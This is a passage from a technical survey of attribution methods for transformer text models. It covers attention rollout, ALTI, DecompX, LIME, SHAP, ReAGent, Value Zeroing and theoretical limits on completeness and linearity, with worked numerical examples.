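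The dispute over attention continued after 2019. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites a deletion test by Serrano and Smith in which attention multiplied by its gradient ranked words better than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when other scoring methods exist. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which uses attention over the sentences of a legal case, still defends the method by repeating the argument that an explanation needn't be the only one.

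### Attention rollout

Neither side of the 2019 dispute tested transformers, whose upper layers apply attention weights to vectors that already mix information from the whole text. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". Above the third layer, the attention weights were almost uniform. They therefore proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back through the layers to the input tokens.

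For each layer, rollout averages the attention matrices of the heads and computes

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Row i of A contains the attention weights for token i. The identity matrix I again stands for the old vector that the layer adds to the output of attention (the residual connection). The two halves keep each row summing to 1. Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives the scores:

R = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · Â⁽²⁾ · Â⁽¹⁾

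Take a text of two tokens and a model with two layers, whose attention matrices are

A⁽¹⁾ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]] and A⁽²⁾ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]]

Averaging each with the identity gives

Â⁽¹⁾ = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]] and Â⁽²⁾ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]]

Information from the first input token reaches the first token's final vector through the first position in layer 1 (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) and through the second position (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05), so the first input token's score is 0.725. The second input token's score is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275. Top-layer attention alone would give both tokens 0.5, and multiplying the matrices without adding the identity would give 0.6 and 0.4, so both the residual connection and the lower layer matter in this example.

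Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the entries of Â as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow to each input token. In the example, at most 0.75 can reach the first token through the first position and 0.2 through the second, so its score is 0.95. The second token's score is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. The method calculates each token's maximum separately, so the scores need not sum to 1.

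In the verb experiment, top-layer attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of replacing each token by an unknown-word token, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a small BERT variant trained for sentiment, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The high correlations for rollout and flow on verbs don't seem to carry over to sentiment classification.

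Rollout doesn't depend on the label, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image transformers. It also leaves out most of what a layer does, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets it only as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden vectors change.

In decoders, rollout also favours tokens near the start, because the first token can attend only to itself while all later tokens can attend to it. If two tokens divide their attention equally among the positions open to them, the second token keeps 75% of its own score in each layer. After 12 layers, it keeps only about 3%, and the other 97% goes to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema suggest normalising for the number of positions that each token can draw on.

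### The vectors that the weights multiply

Attention forms a weighted sum of vectors, so a large weight on a short vector may contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure

‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, f(xⱼ) is token j's vector after the head's learned transformations, and the bars denote length. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while "wonderful" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. Their contributions are 0.08 and 0.4. "The" has four times the weight of "wonderful" but a fifth of the contribution.

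Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT. Many heads give large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. But its transformed vectors are short, and the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. This supports an earlier hypothesis that attending to the separator lets a head do nothing even though its weights must sum to 1. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were not systematically lower.

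Kobayashi and colleagues used either the weights or the vector lengths in a German–English translation model to match source words with their translations, then compared the matches with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths, compared with 28.4% for an established alignment program. This shows that lengths are better than weights for finding translations, but it is less direct evidence about which words a classifier relies on.

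The same researchers then included the residual connection and the normalisation step. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, show that normalisation (LN) can be split exactly. If a vector y is the sum of parts yⱼ, then

LN(y) = Σⱼ [(yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y)] ⊙ γ + β

Here m is the mean of a vector's elements, s(y) is the standard deviation of the complete vector's elements, ⊙ is element-wise multiplication, and γ and β are learned parameters. Every part is divided by the same s(y), so the parts add up to the model's own result, apart from the constant β.

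Kobayashi and colleagues used this decomposition to measure how much of each token's new vector comes from other tokens. The average was 19% in BERT and 16% in RoBERTa, a related model. For BERT, attention weights alone would give 97% and rollout's equal split gives 49%, so rollout exaggerates how fast information moves between tokens. As a rough calculation, if half of each vector came from other tokens in each of 12 layers, only 0.02% of a token's original content would stay in place throughout, compared with about 8% at 19% per layer.

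### GlobEnc and ALTI

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends these single-layer measurements to the whole model. After attention, each layer has a feed-forward network with its own residual connection and normalisation step. *GlobEnc* includes this residual connection and normalisation but leaves out the feed-forward network's direct effect, because its non-linear function can't be split exactly. It measures the length of each token's part of the layer output, then multiplies the resulting matrices as in rollout. It doesn't need to add the identity matrix, because the measured lengths already reflect the residual connection.

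The GlobEnc paper compared several attribution methods with a form of Input×Gradient on film-review sentences. Rollout had an average rank correlation of −0.24 with it. Using vector lengths instead of attention weights raised the correlation to 0.48, and replacing rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection with the actual residual vectors raised it to 0.73. GlobEnc, which also includes both of the layer's normalisation steps, reached 0.77. Including only the first step gave −0.21, so an analysis that covers more of the layer isn't always better. Perhaps the second step reverses part of the first one's rescaling.

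Agreement with a gradient-based method is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since the gradient scores might also be wrong. The comparison still suggests that an analysis should use the actual residual vectors, and that the two normalisation steps help only when the analysis includes both.

Length also ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, yet both would get high scores. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI to address this. ALTI compares each transformed vector Tᵢ(xⱼ) with the output yᵢ of the attention step, after the residual connection and normalisation:

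dᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ)

Ferrando and colleagues prefer the L1 norm, written ‖·‖₁, because a few coordinates in a transformer's vectors have extremely large values, which would dominate a norm that squares them.

Suppose three tokens supply the vectors (2, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, 2), which sum to the output (1, 3). Their Euclidean lengths are about 2.2, 2 and 2.2, so length alone would give each token roughly a third of the credit. Their L1 distances from the output are 3, 6 and 1, and the output's L1 norm is 4. The formula therefore gives 1, 0 and 3, which rescale to contributions of 0.25, 0 and 0.75. The third token now gets most of the credit, and the second, which lowers the output's first number, gets none.

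Like rollout, ALTI multiplies its contribution matrices across layers. It did better than gradient-based methods in Ferrando and colleagues' deletion tests. It leaves out the feed-forward networks, and it can't show evidence against a label because it sets negative contributions to zero. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing and argues that attention weights are only one part of a layer, so analyses should account for the other components too.

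### DecompX

Multiplying matrices of contributions can assign credit to the wrong words, even if the contributions within each layer are measured accurately. Suppose that after layer 1, the vector at "film" is (1, 1), where (1, 0) came from "film" and (0, 1) came from "wonderful". Layer 2 uses only the second number and passes it to the classification token, so all the information that arrives is from "wonderful". But the layer 1 matrix records equal contributions from the two words, so the product of the matrices gives them equal credit.

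DecompX, by the researchers behind GlobEnc, avoids this by keeping the parts separate. At every position i, it stores one vector xᵢ←ₖ for each input token k, and these vectors add up to the model's actual vector xᵢ. For a single attention head, with normalisation and constants left out, the update is

xᵢ←ₖ (new) = xᵢ←ₖ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ←ₖW

W stands for the head's combined transformations. In the example, the part from "film" becomes zero when layer 2 reads it, and the part from "wonderful" receives all the attribution. Storing a separate vector for every pair of tokens takes a lot of memory.

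The feed-forward network is harder to decompose because φ(a + b) usually differs from φ(a) + φ(b) for a non-linear function φ. For a unit with total input z, DecompX replaces φ with the straight line through the origin and the point (z, φ(z)), which multiplies each token's part by φ(z)/z. Suppose "wonderful" supplies 3 and "but" supplies −1, so z = 2. BERT's non-linear function, GELU, turns 2 into about 1.95, so the factor is about 0.977. The parts become 2.93 and −0.98, which still add up to 1.95.

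This is the factor that the ε-rule of LRP uses. Like CP-LRP, DecompX treats attention weights and the spread in the normalisation step as fixed. The two methods should therefore give similar token scores, except for differences in how they handle constants, even though DecompX works forwards and CP-LRP works backwards. Both miss a word's effect on the attention weights, and in the two-word classifier any credit for "wonderful" and "superb" would have to come from the rule for sharing out constants.

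DecompX gets signed scores from its last step, which also passes each token's vector through the classifier. Suppose "wonderful" has the vector (2, 1) at the classification token, "but" has (−1, 1), and the classifier's weights for "positive" are (1, 0.5). The dot products are 2.5 and −0.5, so "but" counts against the label, and the logit is their sum, 2. Without the classifier step, DecompX would have only the vectors' lengths, about 2.2 and 1.4, and "but" would appear to support the label substantially. Ferreira and colleagues use DecompX both with and without the classifier step in their analysis. With it, the scores depend on the label, unlike those of rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI.

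### Decoders and the next token

A decoder's final vector at the last position is the sum of that position's embedding and everything the layers have added to it. The dot product of each addition with the output matrix's vector for a token, such as "Arctic", shows how much that addition directly raises or lowers the token's logit. ALTI-Logit, a 2023 extension of ALTI, uses this to explain next-token predictions. In each layer, it calculates how much attention adds to the logit through each position, and it uses ALTI's matrices from the layers below to divide that amount among the input tokens. If attention to one position adds 2 to the logit, and ALTI traces 70% of that position's vector to "ice" and 30% to "bear", then "ice" gets 1.4 and "bear" gets 0.6. The method then adds up each token's share across all layers.

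ALTI-Logit's scores are signed and belong to a particular token. But it divides the contribution between "ice" and "bear" proportionally, so it can make the same mistake as other methods that multiply matrices. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) identifies another limitation of reading contributions directly off the logit. An early layer may matter mainly because later layers use its output, and the direct dot product doesn't capture this.

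DePass (2025) carries separate vectors through the whole decoder, much as DecompX does for encoders. It runs a modified forward pass with the attention weights and feed-forward activations frozen at their original values. The user chooses what each vector represents, so the same procedure can score input tokens, attention heads or single neurons. Computation grows with the number of items scored, so scoring neurons in a model with thousands per layer requires many batches.

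Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) avoids this by working backwards. If the rest of the model is frozen into a linear map M, a token's contribution to the logit is (xM) · t, where x is its embedding and t is the output matrix's vector for the predicted token. This equals x · (Mt). For example, let x = (1, 2), M = [[1, 0], [1, 3]] and t = (2, −0.5). Working forwards gives xM = (3, 6), whose dot product with t is 3. Working backwards gives Mt = (2, 0.5), whose dot product with x is also 3. DePass does the forward calculation for each item, while LTP carries t back through the layers once and then needs only one dot product per item.

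LTP also accounts for how tokens change the attention weights. In each attention head, it weights the value vectors, which carry the content, by one half, and the queries and keys, whose dot product determines an attention weight, by one quarter each. It uses a linear approximation of the softmax, following AttnLRP. In the feed-forward networks of recent decoders, which multiply a content factor by a gate, it weights each factor by one half.

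The best choice of these shares depends on the purpose. Jantsch and colleagues found that scores for input tokens were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, while scores for heads and neurons were best with about 20%. They use 50% for both.

LTP is a borderline case under this report's definitions. Its inventors describe it as a decomposition method, but it runs a backward pass with modified derivatives, as LRP does. Its scores don't add up to the logit either, because the softmax approximation loses some relevance in every layer. On a normalised scale, the average gap between the summed scores and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for Input×Gradient.

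LTP explains the predicted token's logit, so it misses any part of the model that makes the token more likely only by lowering the logits of other tokens. Jantsch and colleagues did not use the token's probability because its gradient almost vanishes when the model is very confident, which is another case of the saturation problem.

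## Perturbation-based methods

Anyone who uses a perturbation-based method has to decide which words to change and what to put in their place.

### Leaving out one word

The simplest method, leave-one-out (also called erasure or occlusion), scores each word by how far the output falls without it:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

If a model gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and 0.70 without the word "wonderful", the score of "wonderful" is 0.25. The user can delete the word, replace it with a mask token, an unknown-word token or another word, or set its embedding to zero. These choices can give different scores. For example, deleting "wonderful" from "a truly wonderful little film" leaves "a truly little film", which is fluent but seems to describe the film's length.

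*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied leave-one-out to sentiment classifiers. A word's score is the relative increase in −log p when the word is removed, where p is the probability of the correct label. When the model is confident, the score is very sensitive to small drops in p. In one of the paper's models, "masterpiece" had the highest average score, 104. A fall in p from 0.999 to 0.9 gives a score that high, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.1 gives only 3.5.

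Because the measure uses the correct label, a negative score means that the word made the model less likely to predict that label. "Skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". A developer can collect such words to find out what kinds of sentences cause errors.

On the two-word classifier, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), leave-one-out gives both "wonderful" and "superb" a score of 0, because either word alone keeps the output at 1. With "film" added as a weak third word, leave-one-out ranks the words as badly as Input×Gradient does.

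A second technique from Li and colleagues would handle this case by looking for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction, which here is the pair. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra word, so they train a separate model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to find a small set. The technique doesn't give each word a score.

They also found redundancy inside the word vectors. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained vectors, and found that coordinate 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the classifiers, coordinate 26 became dominant. Removing both and retraining didn't reduce performance. A high erasure score therefore shows that a trained model uses a feature, but another model could do the task without it.

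### LIME

LIME removes several words at once, so it can detect that "wonderful" and "superb" matter together. It draws random masks z, which are lists of zeros and ones where 1 keeps a word and 0 removes it. For each mask it runs the model on the altered text and records the output f(z). It then fits a linear model

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

by choosing b and the weights wᵢ to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

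The weight wᵢ is the score of word i. The factor π(z) makes masks close to the full text count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered text and the original, and σ is a width the user sets. For a ten-word text, with cosine distance and σ = 0.25, π(z) is 0.96 when nine words remain, 0.25 when five remain, and 0.0006 when one remains. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of words and scores only those.

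The two-word classifier has only four masks. If they all have equal weight, the best fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂:

| "wonderful" | "superb" | Output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

"Wonderful" scores 0.5, the average output with the word (1) minus the average output without it (0.5). By symmetry, "superb" also scores 0.5. But the fit is off by 0.25 in every row, because no linear formula can reproduce an output that stops rising. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when the model is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring the error of the fit on the sampled masks and showing it to the user.

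The result also depends on π. If the full text has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, both scores fall from 0.5 to 0.2. As the weight of the empty text approaches 0, both scores approach 0, the same value that leave-one-out gives, because the output is 1 in the other three rows. The user's choice of σ can therefore determine whether the two words appear important.

Scores can also vary between runs because the masks are sampled at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking such uncertainty in LIME explanations. Bastings and colleagues found that 1,000 masks gave better results than 100, especially on long texts, but 3,000 brought little further improvement.

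### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's weights are chosen heuristically. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values instead. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution to the model's output over all possible orders of adding the words, one at a time, to an empty text.

In the two-word classifier, "wonderful" and "superb" can be added in either order. The first word added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each word 0.5. Leave-one-out gave each word 0 because it only measures what a word adds when it comes last.

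For n words, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of words that don't include word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. With "film" added to the classifier, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

Shapley values give credit to redundant words, which leave-one-out scores at 0, but they don't distinguish redundant words from words that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if the text contains both "not" and "bad". Removing either word lowers the output to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the word added second gets all the credit and each word comes second in half of the orderings. "Wonderful" and "superb" also get 0.5 each when either word alone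 is enough for an output of 1. Leave-one-out is better for checking whether editing a single word would change the decision, while Shapley values are better for dividing up the credit.

Computing Shapley values exactly takes an output for every subset of the words, which is more than a million subsets for a 20-word text. Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of subsets with the same kind of linear fit as LIME, but with the weights

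π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of words the mask keeps and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. Lundberg and Lee derive this formula from the axioms that define Shapley values. With ten words, a mask that keeps one word or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Nearly empty texts therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME almost ignores them.

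The formula gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, so the fit must be exact on both. For the two-word classifier, this forces the intercept to be 0 and the scores to sum to 1, and by symmetry each word gets 0.5.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that using these weights instead of LIME's greatly changes how credit for non-linear effects is divided. For non-linear models, the regression also estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a small sample of orders did.

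The definition must also specify how to fill in the words outside S, because a model can't run on a text with undefined gaps. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the expected output given the words in S, averaged over what the other words might have been. They approximate this by drawing the missing words independently of those in S or by setting them to an average value, but either method can produce a text that nobody would write.

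### Unnatural texts

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) argues that texts with words removed or replaced by zero vectors make attribution scores misleading. A classifier is trained on complete sentences, so its training doesn't determine what it should output for a sentence containing a zero vector. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when a zero vector replaces "wonderful", part of the fall may be due to the missing word and part to the unusual input, and the two effects can't be separated using the score alone. LIME and Kernel SHAP are more prone to this problem than leave-one-out, because many of their masks remove several words at once.

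Replacing words with a special token can also produce input that is unfamiliar to the classifier. BERT learned to handle mask tokens in its original training, but fine-tuning for a task such as sentiment classification normally uses none. Bastings and colleagues compared ways of replacing words in LIME on BERT classifiers, and the unknown-word token did better than the mask token in most cases. They suggest this is because the unknown-word token appeared in their fine-tuning data. Deleting words gave worse results on average than replacing them.

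Kim and colleagues' remedy is input marginalisation. Instead of one artificial replacement, it averages the classifier's output over the words that could plausibly stand in the gap:

f(x without word i) = Σ_w P(w | the other words) × f(x with w in position i)

Suppose a language model fills the gap in "a truly ___ little film" with "wonderful" (probability 0.3), "charming" (0.4) or "dull" (0.3). Each word produces an ordinary sentence, and the classifier's outputs for the three sentences are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The probability-weighted average is 0.675, so the score of "wonderful" is 0.95 − 0.675 = 0.275.

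A drawback of input marginalisation is that its scores depend on how predictable each word is. After "Los", a language model might assign "Angeles" a probability close to 1. The average output over possible replacements is then nearly the same as the original output, so "Angeles" scores close to 0 even if the classifier relies on that word alone. Input marginalisation measures what a word adds to the information in its context, which isn't always what the classifier uses.

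Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to prompts. Their score for a prompt token is

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

If the response has a probability of 0.02 given the full prompt and 0.005 with the token unknown, the score is log 4 ≈ 1.39. The denominator, 0.005, is an average over every token in the vocabulary. A decoder can compute it without a second model, because it already gives the probability of each token after the ones before it, and Bayes' rule turns these into the probability of a token given the words on both sides. If "Tennessee" and "Paris" are equally likely after "I arrived in", but the next words are "and drove to Nashville", Bayes' rule gives "Tennessee" the higher probability.

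### ReAGent

ReAGent also uses realistic replacements, but changes many tokens at once. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, designed it to explain why a decoder predicted a particular next token. It starts from random scores and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose 30% of the input tokens at random.
2. Replace them with tokens proposed by RoBERTa, which, like BERT, learned to fill in hidden words.
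3. Measure the fall Δ in the probability of the predicted token.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens by log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)) and lower all the others by the same amount.

If the probability falls by 0.6, each replaced token gains about 1.39 and every other token loses 1.39. A single round doesn't show which of the replaced tokens was responsible, but whenever the probability falls sharply, an important token will be among them, so its score rises over many rounds. The procedure stops when replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores still leaves the original prediction among the model's top three. A softmax then normalises the scores.

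In one of Zhao and Shan's examples, the prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee, continues with an irrelevant remark about a phone call, and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city". The model then generates "Nashville". ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city". Integrated Gradients also identified "Tennessee" as important, but it attributed the prediction partly to the irrelevant remark.

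ReAGent had the best faithfulness scores in more than half of the comparisons with seven other methods, across six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Huang and Chan showed that the two measures Zhao and Shan used can favour a method merely because its attribution scores are larger on average, which weakens these results.

It is also unclear whether the realistic replacements made the scores more faithful. Zhao and Shan tried random words from the vocabulary instead of RoBERTa's proposals. The random words did better for all six models on one of the two measures and for four models on the other. RoBERTa clearly made the method faster, taking an average of 108 to 364 rounds per model compared with more than 3,000 for random words.

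### Value Zeroing

Value Zeroing makes its change inside the model, so it does not need a replacement word. To measure how much token i draws on token j in a given layer, it sets token j's value vector, which carries that token's content, to zero in every head and recomputes the layer's output for token i. The score is the cosine distance between the new and original output vectors, which is 0 if they point in the same direction.

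*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* explains why only the value vector should change. Suppose a token divides its attention among three others with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the first altogether would raise the remaining weights to 0.6 and 0.4, because they must sum to 1, and the measured effect would include this shift. Value Zeroing keeps them at 0.3 and 0.2. The recalculated output also passes through the feed-forward network, which GlobEnc and ALTI leave out or cover only in part.

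Like many vector-based methods, Value Zeroing gives a matrix of scores for each layer. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses these matrices to trace which words shape a target word in each layer. The paper that introduced Value Zeroing multiplies the matrices to get whole-model scores, as in rollout, so these scores can have the same errors as those from other methods that multiply contributions across layers. Value Zeroing scores also don't depend on a label, since they measure changes in a vector, not the model's answer.

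Value Zeroing was tested on BERT with sentences such as "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", where only "pictures" determines whether the missing word is "do" or "does". It gave "pictures" and similar cue words more weight than the other layer-by-layer methods did. But its whole-model scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the effect of blanking out each input word, and 0.31 after fine-tuning. These were the highest correlations among the methods compared, so none of them predicted this effect well.

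### Generated text and limited access

Users reading a long answer usually want to know which part of the prompt led to the whole answer or to a particular statement in it, rather than to each token. *ContextCite* (2024) formulates this as context attribution, where the model answers a query using a context such as a set of documents. The quantity to explain is the probability of the whole response given the context and the query, which is the product of its token probabilities.

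Any method that alters the input can use this probability as the output f. Suppose a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, whose product is 0.36. If removing a sentence from the context lowers the first to 0.1, the product falls to 0.072 and the log-probability falls by about 1.61. The model doesn't need to generate a new response, because the calculation uses only the probability of the original one given the altered context.

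However, a chatbot or a company's interface may return only text. The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, LIME, Kernel SHAP | Probability or logit of the answer | A replacement for missing words |
| Input marginalisation | Probability of the label | A language model to propose words |
| ReAGent | Probabilities of the next token | RoBERTa |
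| Shilpika and colleagues' score | Log-probabilities of prompt and response tokens | None |
| Context attribution | Probability of a given response | None |
| Value Zeroing | Internal vectors and parameters | None |
| Energy-based surrogate | Text of the responses | Training for each model |

LIME can also work from text alone by having the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measuring how much the answer changes. This takes many queries for every explanation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (August 2026) avoids the repeated queries by training two smaller networks to stand in for the model.

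The first network assigns an "energy" to a prompt and a response, which should be low if they belong together. It learns to distinguish the target model's real responses from responses by people or other models and from mismatched pieces of prompts and responses. The second network selects prompt sentences for a given response sentence. Its training rewards small selections that have low energy with the response sentence and leave high energy for the remaining sentences. Once both networks are trained, an explanation requires no further queries to the target model. The method need not alter the target model's input, so it is perturbation-based only in the loose sense that it compares complete and incomplete prompts in the first network.

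The method was tested on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. The model received only the selected facts, then only the others, and the score was how much better the original sentence was preserved in the first case. When an entailment model judged this, the method scored 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.228 for Gemma-2-9B, slightly below the text-only version of LIME (0.131 and 0.250). Random selection scored below zero. When the score used the probability of the original sentence instead, LIME's lead was much larger (0.421 against 0.124 for Llama), and matching words between facts and sentences reached 0.725. This last result suggests that the task was easy, because the biographies often repeat the wording of the facts.

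The surrogate therefore seems useful mainly when a user needs many explanations of the same model and can't run all the queries. Its inventors call its scores observational, not causal. The surrogate learns which prompt sentences and response sentences tend to occur together. But a model can write a sentence that matches a fact in the prompt without using the prompt, for example because it learned the same fact in training.

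## What can be proved about attribution scores

One way to choose among attribution methods is to decide which mathematical properties the scores should have and then prove which methods have them. Completeness and linearity are central to this work.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output on the input x and the output on the baseline input x′:

Σᵢ sᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

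If a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the baseline 0.50, a complete method divides the difference of 0.45 among the words.

Linearity concerns models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature (a feature is a single input, such as a word):

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A linear method gives feature i the same score here as it would give if fᵢ were the whole model.

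*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, and that SmoothGrad and LIME are not. For example, LIME's scores for the two-word classifier added up to 1 or 0.4 depending on how it weighted the masks. Input×Gradient and leave-one-out are linear but not complete, since they gave both words a score of 0 although the output rose by 1.

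*Matryoshka attribution*, a September 2026 method for language models, has neither property. It learns scores for a model's internal parts by keeping the k highest-scoring ones active, for various values of k. Adding the same constant to every score leaves this selection unchanged, so the sum of the scores is arbitrary (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026).

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying completeness, linearity and one other common axiom tend to produce similar scores. Agreement between Integrated Gradients and SHAP is therefore weak evidence that either is faithful.

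### Two models with the same score

Completeness sounds like a minimal requirement, but it can hide what a model does near the input. Consider two models with a single numerical feature x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B rises with slope 3 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with slope −1 to 1 at x = 1, and keeps falling.

When a model has only one feature, a complete method must give that feature the score f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9.

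Suppose a user applies a rule to the score to answer the question "would raising x raise the output?" Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate such rules by their sensitivity and specificity. They define sensitivity as the rule's lowest probability of returning "yes" across all models for which "yes" is correct, and specificity as its lowest probability of returning "no" across all models for which "no" is correct. A perfect rule has 1 for both. A rule that ignores the score and returns "yes" with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1.

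No rule based on the scores of A and B can have a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1. If a rule answers "yes" with probability p when the score is 1, it is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p.

Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. In a sum of separate functions, feature i's score depends only on fᵢ, and completeness fixes that score at fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Changing fᵢ anywhere except at those two points therefore leaves every score the same. Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) conclude that no complete and linear method can be guaranteed to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input, provided that the class of possible models is rich enough to include these altered functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The result also applies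 to identifying spurious features and to recourse, the task of finding a change to the input that would change the decision.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class. The scores could still be useful if trained classifiers rarely behave like B. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments used tabular data and images, so they don't show how often the problem arises in text models.

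Methods that don't satisfy completeness can have the same problem. Leave-one-out, for example, gives x a score of 1 in both models, because setting x to the baseline lowers each model's output from 1 to 0.

The gradient does distinguish them, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B, but it only describes the effect of very small changes. Let model C equal A except between x = 0.98 and x = 1.02, where it rises with slope 3 until x = 0.99, falls with slope −1 until x = 1.01, and then rises with slope 3 until it rejoins A. At x = 1, C has the same gradient as B, −1, although raising x by 0.02 or more has the same effect in C as in A.

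Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this result for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a small change to the function near the input can produce any gradient there without affecting the other predictions. They become informative if the gradient and its rate of change both have known limits. Similarly, SHAP is informative for decision trees only if their depth is limited.

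An attribution score is easier to interpret when the user knows something else about the model, such as how smooth it is. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying such information with the explanation. For a text classifier, a user could check whether the gradient stays similar when the embeddings change slightly.

### When the features are words

The impossibility theorem assumes that a feature can take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent. Such a word has no intermediate values where the output could bend as it does in model B. For a one-word text, a complete score equals the change in output when the word is removed.

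With two words, however, neither Shapley values nor Integrated Gradients distinguish a classifier that needs both words from one that needs only one. Shapley values are 0.5 each in both cases, as in the example of "not" and "bad". Integrated Gradients also gives each word 0.5 for both f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), which needs only one word, and g = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which needs both. The gradient and leave-one-out do distinguish them, since both give each word 0 for f and 1 for g.

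Replacing a word raises a further difficulty because one position in a text can hold any of thousands of tokens. The difference in the classifier's output between "wonderful" and a mask token doesn't determine its output for "charming" or "adequate". Questions about replacement are therefore closer to the theorem's setting than questions about deletion. Integrated Gradients is also closer to it, since it treats each of an embedding's 768 numbers as a continuous feature.

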